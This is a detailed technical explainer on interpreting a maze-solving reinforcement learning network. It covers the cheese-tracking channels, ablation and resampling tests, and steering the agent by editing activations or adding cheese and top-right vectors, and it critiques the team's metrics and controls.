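A correlation across mazes doesn't show that the network calculates any of these distances. It could be responding to something that usually accompanies them, such as the arrangement of walls near the cheese. One member of the team was confident that the relationship with the distance from cheese to corner was real, but not that the network uses this exact measure.

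It also doesn't show how many goals the network has. Mini and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the maze in a predictable way, and that this suggests several goals which become active in different contexts. Shard theory, which the team favours, describes trained networks in these terms. But an agent with fixed preferences can also behave differently in different mazes. The team sketched one such agent. It gains some value on every turn from being near the corner and a constant value from being on the cheese's square, it discounts later turns, and it plans as if the game continued after it reached the cheese. The team thought this agent might account for the effects of both walking distance and the distance from cheese to corner. They doubted that it would predict behaviour well in detail, but they didn't test it.

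The regression also covers only one choice per maze, so it can't show whether the mouse's priorities change along the way. A mouse that turns away from the cheese at the decision square might have gone to it from a few squares farther on. The vector fields are more useful here because they cover every square. In some of them, the arrows lead to the cheese from nearby squares and away from it everywhere else.

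## Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A regression on distances can't show whether a mouse that walks past the cheese detected it, so the team looked at the network's activations to find out what it computes about the cheese. Ulisse Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Alex Turner had built a display that redraws the activations whenever the user changes the maze. Peli Grietzer, another team member, looked through the channels at the second block's first residual addition that change when the cheese is removed.

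Channel 55 stood out for its activations, which are typically around 0.6 where the cheese is and around −0.2 elsewhere. When someone drags the cheese, the positive activations follow it. The network therefore probably detects the cheese even when the mouse fails to reach it, although Mini and colleagues don't report whether the positive activations are weaker in mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese.

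### Setting channel 55 to zero

A channel can follow the cheese without influencing the mouse, because later layers may not use it. Grietzer tested whether channel 55 affects the mouse's behaviour with *zero-ablation*. He set all 256 of the channel's activations to zero, let the network finish the forward pass, and compared the vector fields with and without the change. According to Mini and colleagues, he found across dozens of mazes that the change slightly but reliably weakened the pull of the cheese and had no other effects on behaviour.

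This was the team's first sign that they had found a part of the network involved specifically in seeking cheese. The test was informal, though, since Grietzer judged the vector fields by eye and the team gives no figures for the size of the effect. A small effect could mean either that channel 55 matters little or that other channels carry the same information and make up for its loss.

Setting this channel to zero removes its positive activations at the cheese, but also raises its other activations from about −0.2 to zero. A change in behaviour could come from either part of the edit.

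### Choosing channels by eye

Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels at this layer and picked out eleven *cheese channels*, whose positive activations visibly move with the cheese: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They chose these by eye, without a numerical threshold, so someone else might have chosen a different set.

Inspection by eye works best for channels with a bright spot on the cheese and little else. It could easily miss a channel that marks the cheese with unusually *negative* numbers, or one that responds to the cheese only in certain surroundings. It can also miss information spread across several channels. In the input image, for example, the red values alone can't distinguish yellow cheese from anything else with the same amount of red.

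Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the first convolutional layer of a maze network by Langosco and colleagues. They viewed its 64 channels one at a time and saw walls, paths and corners, but no channel that marked the mouse or the cheese. They then treated each position in the grid as a list of 64 numbers, one per channel, and grouped positions with similar lists. Some groups corresponded to the mouse and the cheese.

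Trim and Grayston tried the same approach on the layer that contains channel 55, with much less success. One clustering method put most positions into a single group and left each of the others in a group of its own. They suggest several possible reasons. The network may have discarded details it doesn't need, such as short dead ends, or it may store different kinds of information in different *combinations* of channels. They didn't establish which is right, so this layer may contain information about the cheese that the team's inspection couldn't reveal.

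Scoring every channel would be more systematic than inspecting them by hand. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) also started with inspection by hand, in a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. They labelled 75 of its 96 channels and could find no pattern in the other 21. They then measured how well the activations predicted later moves, and used these scores to label channels automatically in four more networks. A comparable score for the maze network might be how often a channel's highest activation falls on the cheese. This would show whether the eleven form a distinct group or are just the clearest cases among more channels that track the cheese to varying degrees.

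The list may be incomplete. In a later experiment, placing real cheese on a square drew the mouse there more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese.

### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel that moves with the cheese may carry other information, such as the layout of nearby walls. The team hypothesised that the eleven channels affect behaviour only through the position of the cheese in the image, and that everything else the network uses passes through the other 117. They tested this by *resampling*, which replaces activations with those the same network produces on another maze. The idea comes from *causal scrubbing*, a method that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 for testing explanations of how a network works.

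The test has five steps:

1. Run a forward pass with the mouse on each free square of the target maze, and record the probabilities of the moves.
2. Generate a second maze with the cheese at the same place in the image but otherwise unrelated to the first. Run the network on it and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Go back to the target maze. For each position of the mouse, run the forward pass up to the chosen layer, put the saved activations into the eleven channels, leave the other 117 alone and let the network finish.
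4. Compare the new probabilities with the ones from step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the hypothesis is right, two mazes with the cheese in the same place produce identical activations in these channels, so the replacement in step 3 shouldn't change the probabilities. When the second maze has the cheese elsewhere, the channels indicate the wrong position, and the mouse's behaviour should change wherever its decision depends on the cheese's position.

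Resampling avoids the main problem with zero-ablation, because the network produces the replacement values in normal operation. Combining them with the other 117 channels can still be unusual, since those channels still reflect the target maze and may contain information about its cheese's real location.

In the team's forum post, all eleven sets of activations come from the same second maze, but the paper's instructions appear to generate a new maze for each channel. If the paper is right, the test with the cheese elsewhere could give the network eleven conflicting cheese positions at once, which might affect its behaviour differently from eleven channels that all indicate the same wrong position.

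### What happens at the decision square

Mini and colleagues first used 200 mazes to measure how often resampling changed the most likely move at the decision square. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. With 200 mazes, a gap of 29 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

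The cheese position in these channels therefore influences which way the mouse turns. The move may have stayed the same in the other 60 per cent because the mouse was heading for the corner anyway, or because the paths to the old and new cheese positions start with the same move.

The 40 per cent figure doesn't show where the mouse was heading after the change, because the measure counts any new move, even one that doesn't lead towards the position indicated by the resampled activations. The team's pictures, which cover mazes of various sizes, help only partly, because the mouse usually went to the top right whether the resampled activations came from mazes with the cheese in the top right or the bottom right.

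This fits the earlier finding that cheese far from the top-right corner has less influence. But it also makes the top-right pictures weak evidence that the mouse is following the new position, because a mouse that merely stopped responding to the real cheese would probably go to the top right too. Edits that send the mouse to other parts of the maze are better evidence.

### Averaging over the whole maze

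The second measurement looks much less impressive. For the first 30 maze seeds, the team calculated how much resampling changed the probabilities at every free square, and took the average. They did the same for eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

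The second row shows whether most channels at this layer depend on the cheese's position, in which case the chosen eleven would not be unusual. When the cheese was elsewhere, the change was about 43 per cent larger for the cheese channels but slightly smaller for the other channels.

This control is too coarse to show that the list of eleven is complete. A random draw of eleven channels from 117 has less than a one-in-ten chance of including any particular channel, so if the team overlooked two or three cheese channels, most draws would contain none of them.

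The measure behind these figures is the *total variation distance*. If p is the original probability of each move a and q is the new one, the distance at a square is:

TV = ½ × Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

In the earlier example, an edit lowers the probability of going up at the decision square from 0.55 to 0.10 and raises that of going right from 0.30 to 0.75. The total variation distance there is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, or 45 per cent. If the maze has 100 free squares and the probabilities at the other 99 stay the same, the average over the maze is only 0.45 per cent, even though the mouse now usually turns towards the corner instead of the cheese at the decision square.

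So an average change of about 1 per cent is compatible with a large effect on the route. Most squares lie in corridors or dead ends, where the best move is the same wherever the mouse is going, and these squares dilute the changes at the few junctions that matter. (Mini and colleagues also describe their measure as an average absolute difference, which would differ from this formula by a constant factor. That affects the size of the percentages, but not the comparison between them.)

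The decision-square measure can exaggerate in the opposite direction. Suppose the probability of going up falls from 0.41 to 0.40 while the probability of going right rises from 0.40 to 0.41. The most likely move has changed, so this counts as much as a complete reversal, although the mouse's behaviour is almost the same. The 40 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the mouse changed destination in 40 per cent of mazes.

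As a compromise, a reader of the forum post proposed using the probabilities at all the squares to calculate where the mouse would spend its time in the long run, with and without resampling. A change at a junction that sends the mouse to another part of the maze would then affect the result a lot, while small changes in corridors it rarely visits would barely affect it.

### Why 0.88 per cent is too much

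The figure for cheese in the same place is 0.88 per cent, which is 70 per cent of the figure for cheese elsewhere. It would be zero if the eleven channels carried only the position of the cheese. It is also higher than the 0.60 per cent for the other channels, even though the hypothesis allows those to carry any information about the maze. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

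Mini and colleagues reply that they probably selected channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's moves. To support this, they compare channel 55 with channel 52, which they picked at random. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 per cent with the cheese elsewhere. For channel 52, both figures were 0.06 per cent. One randomly chosen channel is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because cheese-seeking is a large part of what the mouse does.

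It explains only why 0.88 is higher than 0.60, not why it is higher than zero. Replacing activations with exact copies has no effect, however influential the channels are, so these activations must differ between mazes with the cheese in the same place, and some of the differences must affect the mouse's moves. Selecting influential channels would only magnify the effects of these differences.

The extra information could be about the walls around the cheese, which differ in the second maze and might alter the positive activations slightly. It could also be about the mouse's position. The mouse is in a different place in the second maze, and the saved activations stay the same while the experimenters move the mouse around the target maze. Mini and colleagues don't separate these possibilities, but they could by changing one feature of the second maze at a time.

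The hypothesis looks better in the forum post's examples than in the averages. In the maze from seed 0, resampling changed the probabilities by 0.2 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.3 per cent with the cheese elsewhere. The ratio is more than six to one, compared with about 1.4 to one across the 30 mazes. The team notes that another resampling on seed 0 gave a figure higher than 0.2 per cent.

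The strict version of the hypothesis is therefore false, and the paper accepts a weaker one, in which the channels affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's position and weakly through other factors. The decision-square results fit this better than the averages do, because resampling with the cheese in the same place caused about a quarter as many changes there as resampling with the cheese elsewhere (11 against 40 per cent). Perhaps the other information mainly causes small adjustments across the maze, which rarely change the most likely move, while the cheese's position can change the choice at a junction. Testing eleven other channels at the decision square would help to check this, but the paper reports that control only for the averages.

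### The negative activations

Most of channel 55's activations are negative in a typical maze, and the team saw no obvious pattern in the negative values. They suspected that these were "random garbage" and that the channel's influence comes mainly from its positive activations.

The network's design partly supports this. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, so the negative activations can't affect the correction that the block computes. But the block then adds its original input, including the negative values, to that correction. The negative values therefore reach the convolutional layer at the start of the third block and can still affect the mouse's moves.

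The team set one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, at a spot they wanted the mouse to visit, and set all the others to −0.2. This steered the mouse about as well as changing only that one activation. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, probably because the replacement also erased the positive activations there. The exact pattern of negative activations therefore seems to matter little for steering the mouse, though their average level may still matter.

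Mini and colleagues also appeal to the resampling results. Resampling replaces the activations far from the cheese with numbers that describe different walls. They argue that resampling with the cheese in the same place would have changed behaviour more if those numbers mattered. This argument is weaker than the first, because resampling did change behaviour in that condition, and the negative activations are one possible cause. The negative activations may have a small influence in channel 55 and a larger one in some of the other ten channels, for which the team describes no similar test.

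Negative activations can carry information. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels store planned moves as positive numbers, while negative numbers at obstacles stop a plan from extending through them. The negative values can also spread backwards along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so another plan can take over. That network has a different design and keeps a memory between moves, so the finding doesn't apply directly to the maze network, but it is good reason to test negative activations before dismissing them as noise.

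### Channels 42 and 55

Mini and colleagues describe the network's representation of the cheese as redundant, and the eleven channels look like copies of one another. Two channels that follow the same object can still affect later layers differently. Channel 42 is the team's main example.

Inserting a large positive activation into channel 55 could often draw the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Channel 88 behaved in much the same way. Channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. The paper later leaves it out of the seven channels that the team calls "effective" for steering (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113).

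Mini also compared the channels using *integrated gradients*. This method gradually moves the activations from a baseline, such as all zeros, to their real values. Along the way, it adds up how sensitive the output is to each activation to estimate how much each one contributes. The team says this showed that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently, but the post doesn't include the measurements.

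A member of the team suggested in the comments that each channel acts as a "perceptual gate" to a separate computation, and that each computation makes the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the network has several partly independent mechanisms for seeking cheese, which would fit shard theory.

The difference has simpler possible explanations. The fully connected layers near the end have separate weights for each position, so they could give the same signal more influence in one part of the maze than in another. The convolutional layers before them may also combine channel 42 with information about nearby walls that channel 55's effect doesn't depend on. Either arrangement could make channel 42's effect local even if the channel has no separate role in seeking cheese.

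Mini and colleagues write that they don't understand how to steer the mouse reliably with channel 42, or when its positive activations have a strong effect. They also don't yet understand in depth how later layers use any of the eleven channels. The paper refers to "goal-motivation circuits", and the team has identified places where information about the cheese is available and has some influence on the mouse. A full description of a circuit would also explain how the network computes these activations and how they lead to a move.

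## Redirecting the agent through the cheese channels

If later layers use the positive activations in channel 55 to locate the cheese, then putting a positive activation elsewhere in the channel should draw the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Alex Turner suspected this would work and tried it without first writing down a prediction, as Mini and colleagues admit. Changing one activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze.

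### Changing one activation

To steer the mouse toward a square, the experimenter multiplies the square's coordinates on the 25×25 game grid by 16/25 to find the matching position in the 16×16 channel. A point 20 squares across and 10 up becomes a point 12.8 activations across and 6.4 up. The experimenter sets the activation there to +5.5, leaves the others unchanged and runs the rest of the forward pass, then repeats this each time the mouse moves.

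Real cheese typically produces a value of about 0.6 in channel 55, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the usual strength. Mini and colleagues tried a range of strengths and chose this one by hand on the maze from seed 0. The edit may therefore work better in that maze than in others. It might need to be this strong because the other ten cheese channels still mark the real cheese.

In three of the team's four main examples, the mouse went to the marked spot and ignored the cheese. In the fourth, the team couldn't steer it there. The team then made the same edits in 14 other mazes of the same size, with mixed results. In some of these mazes, the most probable path didn't change. When the marked spot was far from the route to the top-right corner, the mouse tended to go to the top right anyway.

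Mini and colleagues point out that conflicting signals, with cheese on the left in one channel and on the right in another, could have seriously impaired the network's ability to solve mazes if it used the cheese's position to work out where the top right is. In the successful examples, the mouse still finds its way along the corridors to the marked spot.

### Scoring every square

To measure how well the edits work across whole mazes, the team aimed at every free square in turn and calculated a *normalized path probability* for each one. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path from the start to the target. If the path has t moves, and the policy π gives move a_i a probability of π(a_i | s_i) at square s_i, the score is:

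P_path = (π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_(t−1) | s_(t−1)))^(1/t)

Suppose a target is four moves away, and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance that the mouse walks straight there is the product of these, about 0.36. The score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.78. Taking the root prevents distant squares from scoring lower just because the mouse needs more moves to reach them. If every correct move has a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 whether the path has four moves or forty.

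Mini and colleagues used the first 100 maze seeds and removed the cheese from each maze to reduce the variation in the results. They compared five conditions, but give average scores for only two of them, both on 13×13 mazes:

| Condition | Change for each target square | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | Not given |
| Channel 55 | One activation at +5.5 | 0.647 |
| Seven "effective" channels | One activation in each at +2.3 | Not given |
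| All eleven cheese channels | One activation in each at +1.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese | Cheese placed on the target | Not given |

The figure of 0.647 is hard to interpret because the average for the unedited network is missing. The score counts a mouse that only passes through the target, so squares on the way to the corner can score well without any edit. The team's heatmaps, which colour each square by its score, show that the edits raise the scores of other squares, but not by how much on average.

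The sample is probably small too. The first 100 seeds seem to include only about eight 13×13 mazes, judging by the team's further examples. One of them is seed 0, the maze used to tune the single-channel edit.

Editing all eleven channels scores higher than editing channel 55 alone, and the seven-channel edit falls in between. Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of both the single-channel and eleven-channel edits for the best performance, so a stronger edit to channel 55 alone probably wouldn't match the eleven-channel score. They take the difference as evidence that the cheese-seeking circuits are spread over several channels.

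Going from seven channels to eleven adds channels 7, 42, 44 and 99, but also lowers the strength from +2.3 to +1.0. The gain may come from the four extra channels, or the weaker edit may disturb the network less. Testing both sets at the same strengths would separate the two explanations.

### From scores to arrivals

The small gap between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over a long path. If every correct move on a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move or a pause about 0.02 per cent of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 0.07 per cent of the time, roughly four times as often. This is only an illustration, because the two figures are averages over many squares and real probabilities vary widely from one step to the next.

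The mouse can still reach the target often despite these tiny percentages. If it made the correct move with a probability of 0.647 at every square and otherwise stood still, it would always get there eventually, even though its chance of doing so without pausing would be 0.02 per cent.

The score can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the direct path has 20 steps, and the correct move has a probability of 0.99 at 19 of them but only 0.01 at one junction. The mouse walks the direct path less than 1 per cent of the time, but the score is about 0.79, which is higher than either of the team's averages. One bad junction has little effect on a geometric mean of 20 numbers, even though it can decide where the mouse ends up.

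In a forum post about the paper, Mini and colleagues say that the score "roughly measures" how likely the policy is to visit a part of the maze. The score is useful for comparing edits on the same set of squares, but it isn't a success rate. The team could have calculated a success rate from the move probabilities at every square, such as the chance that the mouse reaches the target within 200 moves.

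### Distance from the route to the corner

The edits work best for squares on or near the path from the start to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues grouped the target squares in all 100 mazes by walking distance from this path and plotted the average score with the seven-channel edit. The score is about 0.9 for squares on the path, drops below 0.3 by 25 steps away and levels off around 0.2 for the most distant squares.

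A mouse that chose evenly among its five possible moves would score 0.2 everywhere, so for the most distant squares the edited policy does no better on this measure than random moves. The edit still helps there, since the average ratio of the edited score to the unedited score is above 1 at every distance. Without the edit, the policy must favour moves that lead away from these squares, and the edit only partly overcomes this. The averages for distant squares are less certain, because only large mazes contain them.

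The behavioural statistics showed that real cheese also has less influence far from the corner. This fits the idea that the edit works through the network's ordinary response to cheese, but the evidence is weak. Any artificial push would have to compete with the pull of the corner, and would probably fail most often where the two point in different directions.

The results for maze size seem to conflict. In their first post, Mini and colleagues showed edits to all the cheese channels in three randomly generated mazes, which they hadn't selected for impressiveness. One responded poorly and a larger one seemed "to allow greater retargetability", which could suggest that small mazes respond less. But when the team later measured 100 mazes, the average score fell as the mazes got larger.

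The later result is better evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the edit has less effect in small mazes. Few squares in a small maze are far from the path to the corner, so scores can be high there even if the edit changes little. A 3×3 maze also covers a patch of the channel only about two activations wide, which leaves almost no room to mark one square without marking its neighbour. To test whether maze size matters, the team would have to compare edited and unedited scores for each size.

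In the discussion under the first post, a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes with the cheese still in the top right. A team member guessed about 50 per cent for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right, with changes to about eleven activations, but added that they hadn't "run the stats". The team member had watched many edited runs, but nobody on the team has reported a measurement that would confirm the guesses. The later distance plot can't be used to compare the two corners, because it groups squares only by their distance from the path.

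### Why real cheese works better

Placing real cheese on the target square produces higher scores than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues think the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms. They reason that if the eleven channels were the network's only way of tracking the cheese, editing them would probably work as well as moving the cheese.

The later layers receive information only through the 128 channels at this point, because no connection bypasses the residual addition. When real cheese redirects the agent better than the edit does, the difference must therefore come from the other 117 channels or from activity in the eleven that the edit doesn't reproduce.

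The edit crudely imitates cheese by putting the same value, +1.0, at one position in each of the eleven channels. Real cheese can affect a whole patch of activations, and the strength and shape of this effect may differ between channels. The conversion from 25×25 to 16×16 can also put the edit slightly off target. Any of these differences could make the edit weaker than real cheese, even if the team had found every channel that matters.

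To separate the two explanations more cleanly, the experimenter could place real cheese on the target, save the complete activation grids of the eleven channels, remove the cheese, and insert the saved grids into a forward pass on the maze without cheese. If the mouse still went to the target less often than with real cheese, the missing influence would have to come from the other 117 channels. The team's resampling experiment was similar, but it took activations from unrelated mazes, so it also brought in information about different walls.

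The team chose the eleven channels by eye, so there are probably more cheese channels. The gap between the effects of the edits and of real cheese is consistent with this, but it can't show how many more there are or how much they matter.

### Between the edit and the move

A successful edit is stronger evidence about cause than the regression on distances. The maze, the mouse's position and the network's parameters all stay the same, and only the chosen activation differs at that layer. If the mouse takes another route, the activation must have caused the change. The result is also more specific than the resampling figures, which include any new move at the decision square, because the mouse often goes to the place the experimenter marked.

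This shows that channel 55 can causally affect the mouse's route, but not that it does so in the same way in an unedited run. A value of +5.5 is far above what cheese normally produces, and the later layers were probably not trained on values that large. They might respond in ways that have little to do with finding cheese.

The eleven-channel edit partly answers this concern. Its value of +1.0 is less than twice the usual value in channel 55, and it steers the mouse better than the extreme edit does. Channel 42's more local effect also suggests that a large number in an arbitrary channel wouldn't attract the mouse everywhere. But none of the five conditions applies the same edit to channels that don't follow the cheese, which would be the most direct control.

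The layers after the edit remain largely unexplained. Seven convolutional layers and the fully connected layers must turn a mark on the map into a choice between up, right, down and left. For a distant target, the correct first move depends on the walls in between and may lead away from the target.

Taufeeque and colleagues got further with this step in their Sokoban network. Each channel that stores plans has an assigned direction, and a high activation at a location means that the agent will push a box there in that direction. They also found that the filters connecting these channels encode the change in position that a move produces, which helps explain how the network extends a plan from one square to the next. Channel 55 in the maze network marks a place but contains no comparable information about how to get there.

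The later layers might only make moves in the general direction of the mark more likely, without working out a full route. In a maze without loops, the walls would often limit the mouse to the right path anyway. This would be enough for a target up and to the right of the mouse, where the policy already tends to go, but it would often fail for a target that the mouse can reach only by first walking away from it. Comparing the two kinds of target at the same distance from the path to the corner would show whether the edit directs the mouse to a specific location or only makes it more likely to move in one direction.

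## Adding and subtracting the cheese and top-right vectors

The hand edits copy only the most visible part of the network's response to cheese, a high number at one position in a few channels. An experimenter can instead record the whole response, across all 128 channels, and add it to later forward passes or subtract it from them. Mini and colleagues first tried to edit the network this way, before they found the cheese channels.

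### The cheese vector

They run the network twice on the same maze, with the mouse on its starting square both times. The cheese is present in the first run and absent in the second. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives the *cheese vector*, a list of 32,768 numbers. If A(m, c, x) stands for the activations in maze m with the cheese at c and the mouse at x, and ∅ stands for no cheese, then:

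cheese vector = A(m, c, start) − A(m, ∅, start)

They then change the activations at the same layer in later forward passes, for every position x of the mouse:

new activations = A(m, c, x) + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it. Mini and colleagues tried tuning α, but this made no appreciable difference.

Suppose the layer had only two activations. With the mouse at the start, they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). Subtracting it at the start gives (0, 2) by definition, so the later layers receive exactly what they would receive in a maze without cheese. When the mouse moves to another square, the activations are (2, 5) with the cheese and (1.4, 3.7) without it. Subtracting the same cheese vector there gives (1, 4), which is close to the no-cheese activations but not equal to them, so the later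 layers won't necessarily produce similar outputs for the two.

The team calls the edit non-trivial because they compute the vector with the mouse at its starting square but apply it at every mouse position. The cancellation can fail, but the network's design makes it more accurate than the example suggests. At this layer, each activation depends on only a patch of the image. If the cheese is outside that patch, the cheese vector is zero there and subtracting it changes nothing. If the patch contains the cheese but neither the mouse's starting square nor its current one, the cheese changes the activation by the same amount at both mouse positions, so the subtraction cancels it exactly. Errors can arise only in activations whose patch contains the cheese and at least one of those two squares.

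Given how far a pixel's influence spreads by this layer, the mouse and the cheese can share a patch only if they are within about 15 squares of each other both horizontally and vertically. In a very large maze with the cheese far from the start, the edited activations therefore match the no-cheese activations exactly for many mouse positions. In smaller mazes they can differ for any position, though probably not by much when the mouse is some distance from the cheese.

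### Subtracting the vector in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues tested the edit on seeds 0 to 99, using a separate cheese vector for each maze. At the decision square, subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of the first step towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of the first step towards the corner rose substantially, while the other moves barely changed. The probability of going for the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, and there by just 0.005. (Many random mazes have no decision square, and the team doesn't explain how it dealt with these, so the real number of mazes may be below 100.)

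This effect is far bigger than the one Grietzer saw when he set channel 55 to zero. This makes sense because the cheese vector covers every channel at this layer, including any cheese channels the team missed when identifying them by eye.

A large disturbance of any kind might also stop the mouse from reaching the cheese. To check this, Mini and colleagues generated random numbers about as large as the entries of the cheese vector and added them to the activations. The policy became incoherent, with short arrows pointing in all directions. When they subtracted the cheese vector instead, the mouse could still find its way through the maze.

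The random numbers are a rather harsh control, however. The cheese vector is zero in every activation that the cheese can't influence, which is more than half of the layer. If the team spread the noise over the whole layer, it disturbed far more activations than the cheese vector does. A cheese vector from a different maze would be a fairer control. The team tested one for another purpose, applying the vector from seed 0 in seed 3, and it had no effect on the vector field. An edit with the same structure and size therefore did not change the policy when it came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. This is better evidence than the noise test that the subtraction acts on information about the cheese in a particular maze.

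### Hiding the cheese at one location

A cheese vector from one maze did not work in all others, and adding it did not make the mouse keener on cheese. Both results contradicted the team's first idea, that the vector might turn a general motivation to seek cheese up or down. Grietzer then suggested that the edit affects only the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the image. Subtracting the vector would remove the signs of cheese there and leave the rest of the network's processing unchanged.

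If he is right, a cheese vector should work in another maze where the cheese is at the same place in the image. The team found two such mazes, seeds 0 and 795, which have different walls. Subtracting seed 0's vector in seed 795 made the mouse ignore the cheese. The vector also often works when the cheese in the second maze is up to two squares away horizontally and vertically, but usually not beyond that. Two squares correspond to about 1.3 positions in a channel, which is roughly the tolerance to expect if the vector erases a small blurred mark. Mini and colleagues conclude that the vector depends on the cheese's location and not on the walls. They base the two-square limit on inspecting vector fields and don't report how often transfer fails within it.

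If subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese location from the network, it should also produce the same policy as deleting the cheese from the maze. The two vector fields are practically identical in seeds 0 and 12, but they differ in seed 7 and, according to the team, in a few other mazes. The team therefore describes "hides the cheese location" as an important but incomplete approximation.

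Seed 7 may still fit the explanation, because its maze is only 5×5 squares, compared with 23×23 for seed 12. The subtraction can leave an error only in activations that depend on both the mouse and the cheese, and a 5×5 maze has many of these because the mouse is always close to the cheese. The vector may just be hiding the cheese badly in seed 7. The team doesn't discuss this possibility, and three mazes can't confirm it, but one could check whether the mismatch shrinks as mazes get larger and the mouse gets farther from the cheese.

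A reader of the team's post was fairly sure that the edit simply stops the agent from seeing the cheese. The reader compared it to subtracting the cheese from the pixels of the input image, which would delete the cheese from the picture. The reader expected subtraction to have the same effect at later layers for as long as the network is mostly decoding the image, and proposed that the layer where it stops working is where the network starts to plan its moves.

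Turner mentions in a footnote that the team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and chose the one that "seemed interesting". The choice is a little odd, because the edit ought to work at least as well at the earlier residual additions. Each activation there depends on a smaller patch of the image, so fewer of them mix the cheese with the mouse. Nobody has reported the results for every layer, so it's unclear whether the edit failed at the earlier ones or just looked less interesting.

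If the hidden-cheese explanation is right, the drop from 0.81 to 0.03 mostly measures how much the mouse's choice at the decision square depends on detecting the cheese. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show a change in what the network pursues, since the network might still pursue any cheese it detects.

### Why adding the vector does nothing

Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect on the probability of moving towards the cheese. The median probability was already 0.81, so in half of the mazes it could rise by at most 0.19. However, the vector also had almost no effect in the many mazes where the probability had plenty of room to rise, including those where the mouse normally ignores the cheese.

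On Grietzer's account, the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger cheese signal in the same place adds no new information. This requires the later layers to treat cheese as roughly either present or absent at a location, rather than respond in proportion to the activations. The edits to channel 55 don't fully fit this account, because they steered the mouse better at well above the usual strength. But they changed only one channel, and the extra strength may have made up for that.

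The name "asymmetry" can also mislead, since the two edits start from different situations. The team both adds and subtracts the vector in mazes that contain cheese. If they added it in the same maze *without* cheese, with the mouse at the start, the result would be:

A(m, ∅, start) + [A(m, c, start) − A(m, ∅, start)] = A(m, c, start)

The later layers would receive exactly what real cheese produces. Adding the vector would then make the mouse seek cheese as much as it normally does from that square. The vector can work in both directions, but in these experiments it has something to remove and nothing to supply. (Even this isn't universal, as adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking on seed 0 in the sibling network trained on a 6×6 region.)

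### The top-right vector

The team had more trouble finding a second vector. Turner looked for others and failed. A colleague then objected that the maze network should have more than one if the method were as general as Turner believed. Turner decided he would be much more pessimistic about the method if he couldn't find another within a day.

Turner started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse tends more strongly to go to the top right when it can reach a square closer to the top-right corner. Turner therefore altered a maze so that a path led to that corner, and compared the activations for the altered and original mazes. He gave this a 30 per cent chance of working, and it worked on the first attempt.

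If m* is the altered maze, the *top-right vector* is:

top-right vector = A(m*, c, start) − A(m, c, start)

The mouse is on the starting square and the cheese is in the same place in both runs. As before, the experimenter adds the vector at the same layer for every mouse position. Turner found that opening an isolated square in the extreme corner wasn't enough, because the mouse needed a path to it.

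The main text of the paper prints a different formula, with the original maze first and the cheese missing from the second run:

A(m, c, start) − A(m*, ∅, start)

Adding and subtracting A(m*, c, start) splits this into two familiar parts:

[A(m, c, start) − A(m*, c, start)] + [A(m*, c, start) − A(m*, ∅, start)]

The first bracket is the top-right vector with its sign reversed, and the second is the cheese vector of the altered maze. Adding the printed version would therefore subtract the top-right vector and add a cheese vector, neither of which has much effect in the 5×5 network. Subtracting it would draw the mouse to the corner and also hide the cheese. In the experiments, however, adding the vector attracted the mouse to the corner and subtracting it had no effect, which supports the order in the paper's appendix, altered maze minus original.

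It is harder to tell from the results whether the cheese was present in both runs. With the order corrected, a version that removed the cheese would also send the mouse to the corner more often, partly by hiding the cheese. But Turner says he left the cheese unmodified, and the appendix doesn't mention removing it, so the printed formula is almost certainly wrong about both the order and the cheese.

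### A stronger pull towards the corner

In the test on 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector raised the probability of the first step towards the corner at the decision square. Mini and colleagues plot this result but give no averages. In seed 0, the mouse normally stops short of the corner, but with the vector added it goes all the way up. Most of the change in that maze is in the upper right quarter. Turner shows similar results for seeds 2 and 22. The effect is usually weaker in small mazes, and there is none in the 3×3 maze from seed 1.

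Turner was puzzled that this works, since training never prepared the network for such additions. The reasoning that applies to the cheese vector partly explains it. With the mouse at the start, adding the top-right vector to the original maze gives exactly A(m*, c, start), so the later layers receive the same input as if the path to the corner were really there. The same holds at any other square, as long as both that square and the start are far enough from the altered part of the maze. Over much of a large maze, Turner's edit therefore reproduces the effect on the activations of Grietzer's original change to the walls, which made the mouse go to the corner more often.

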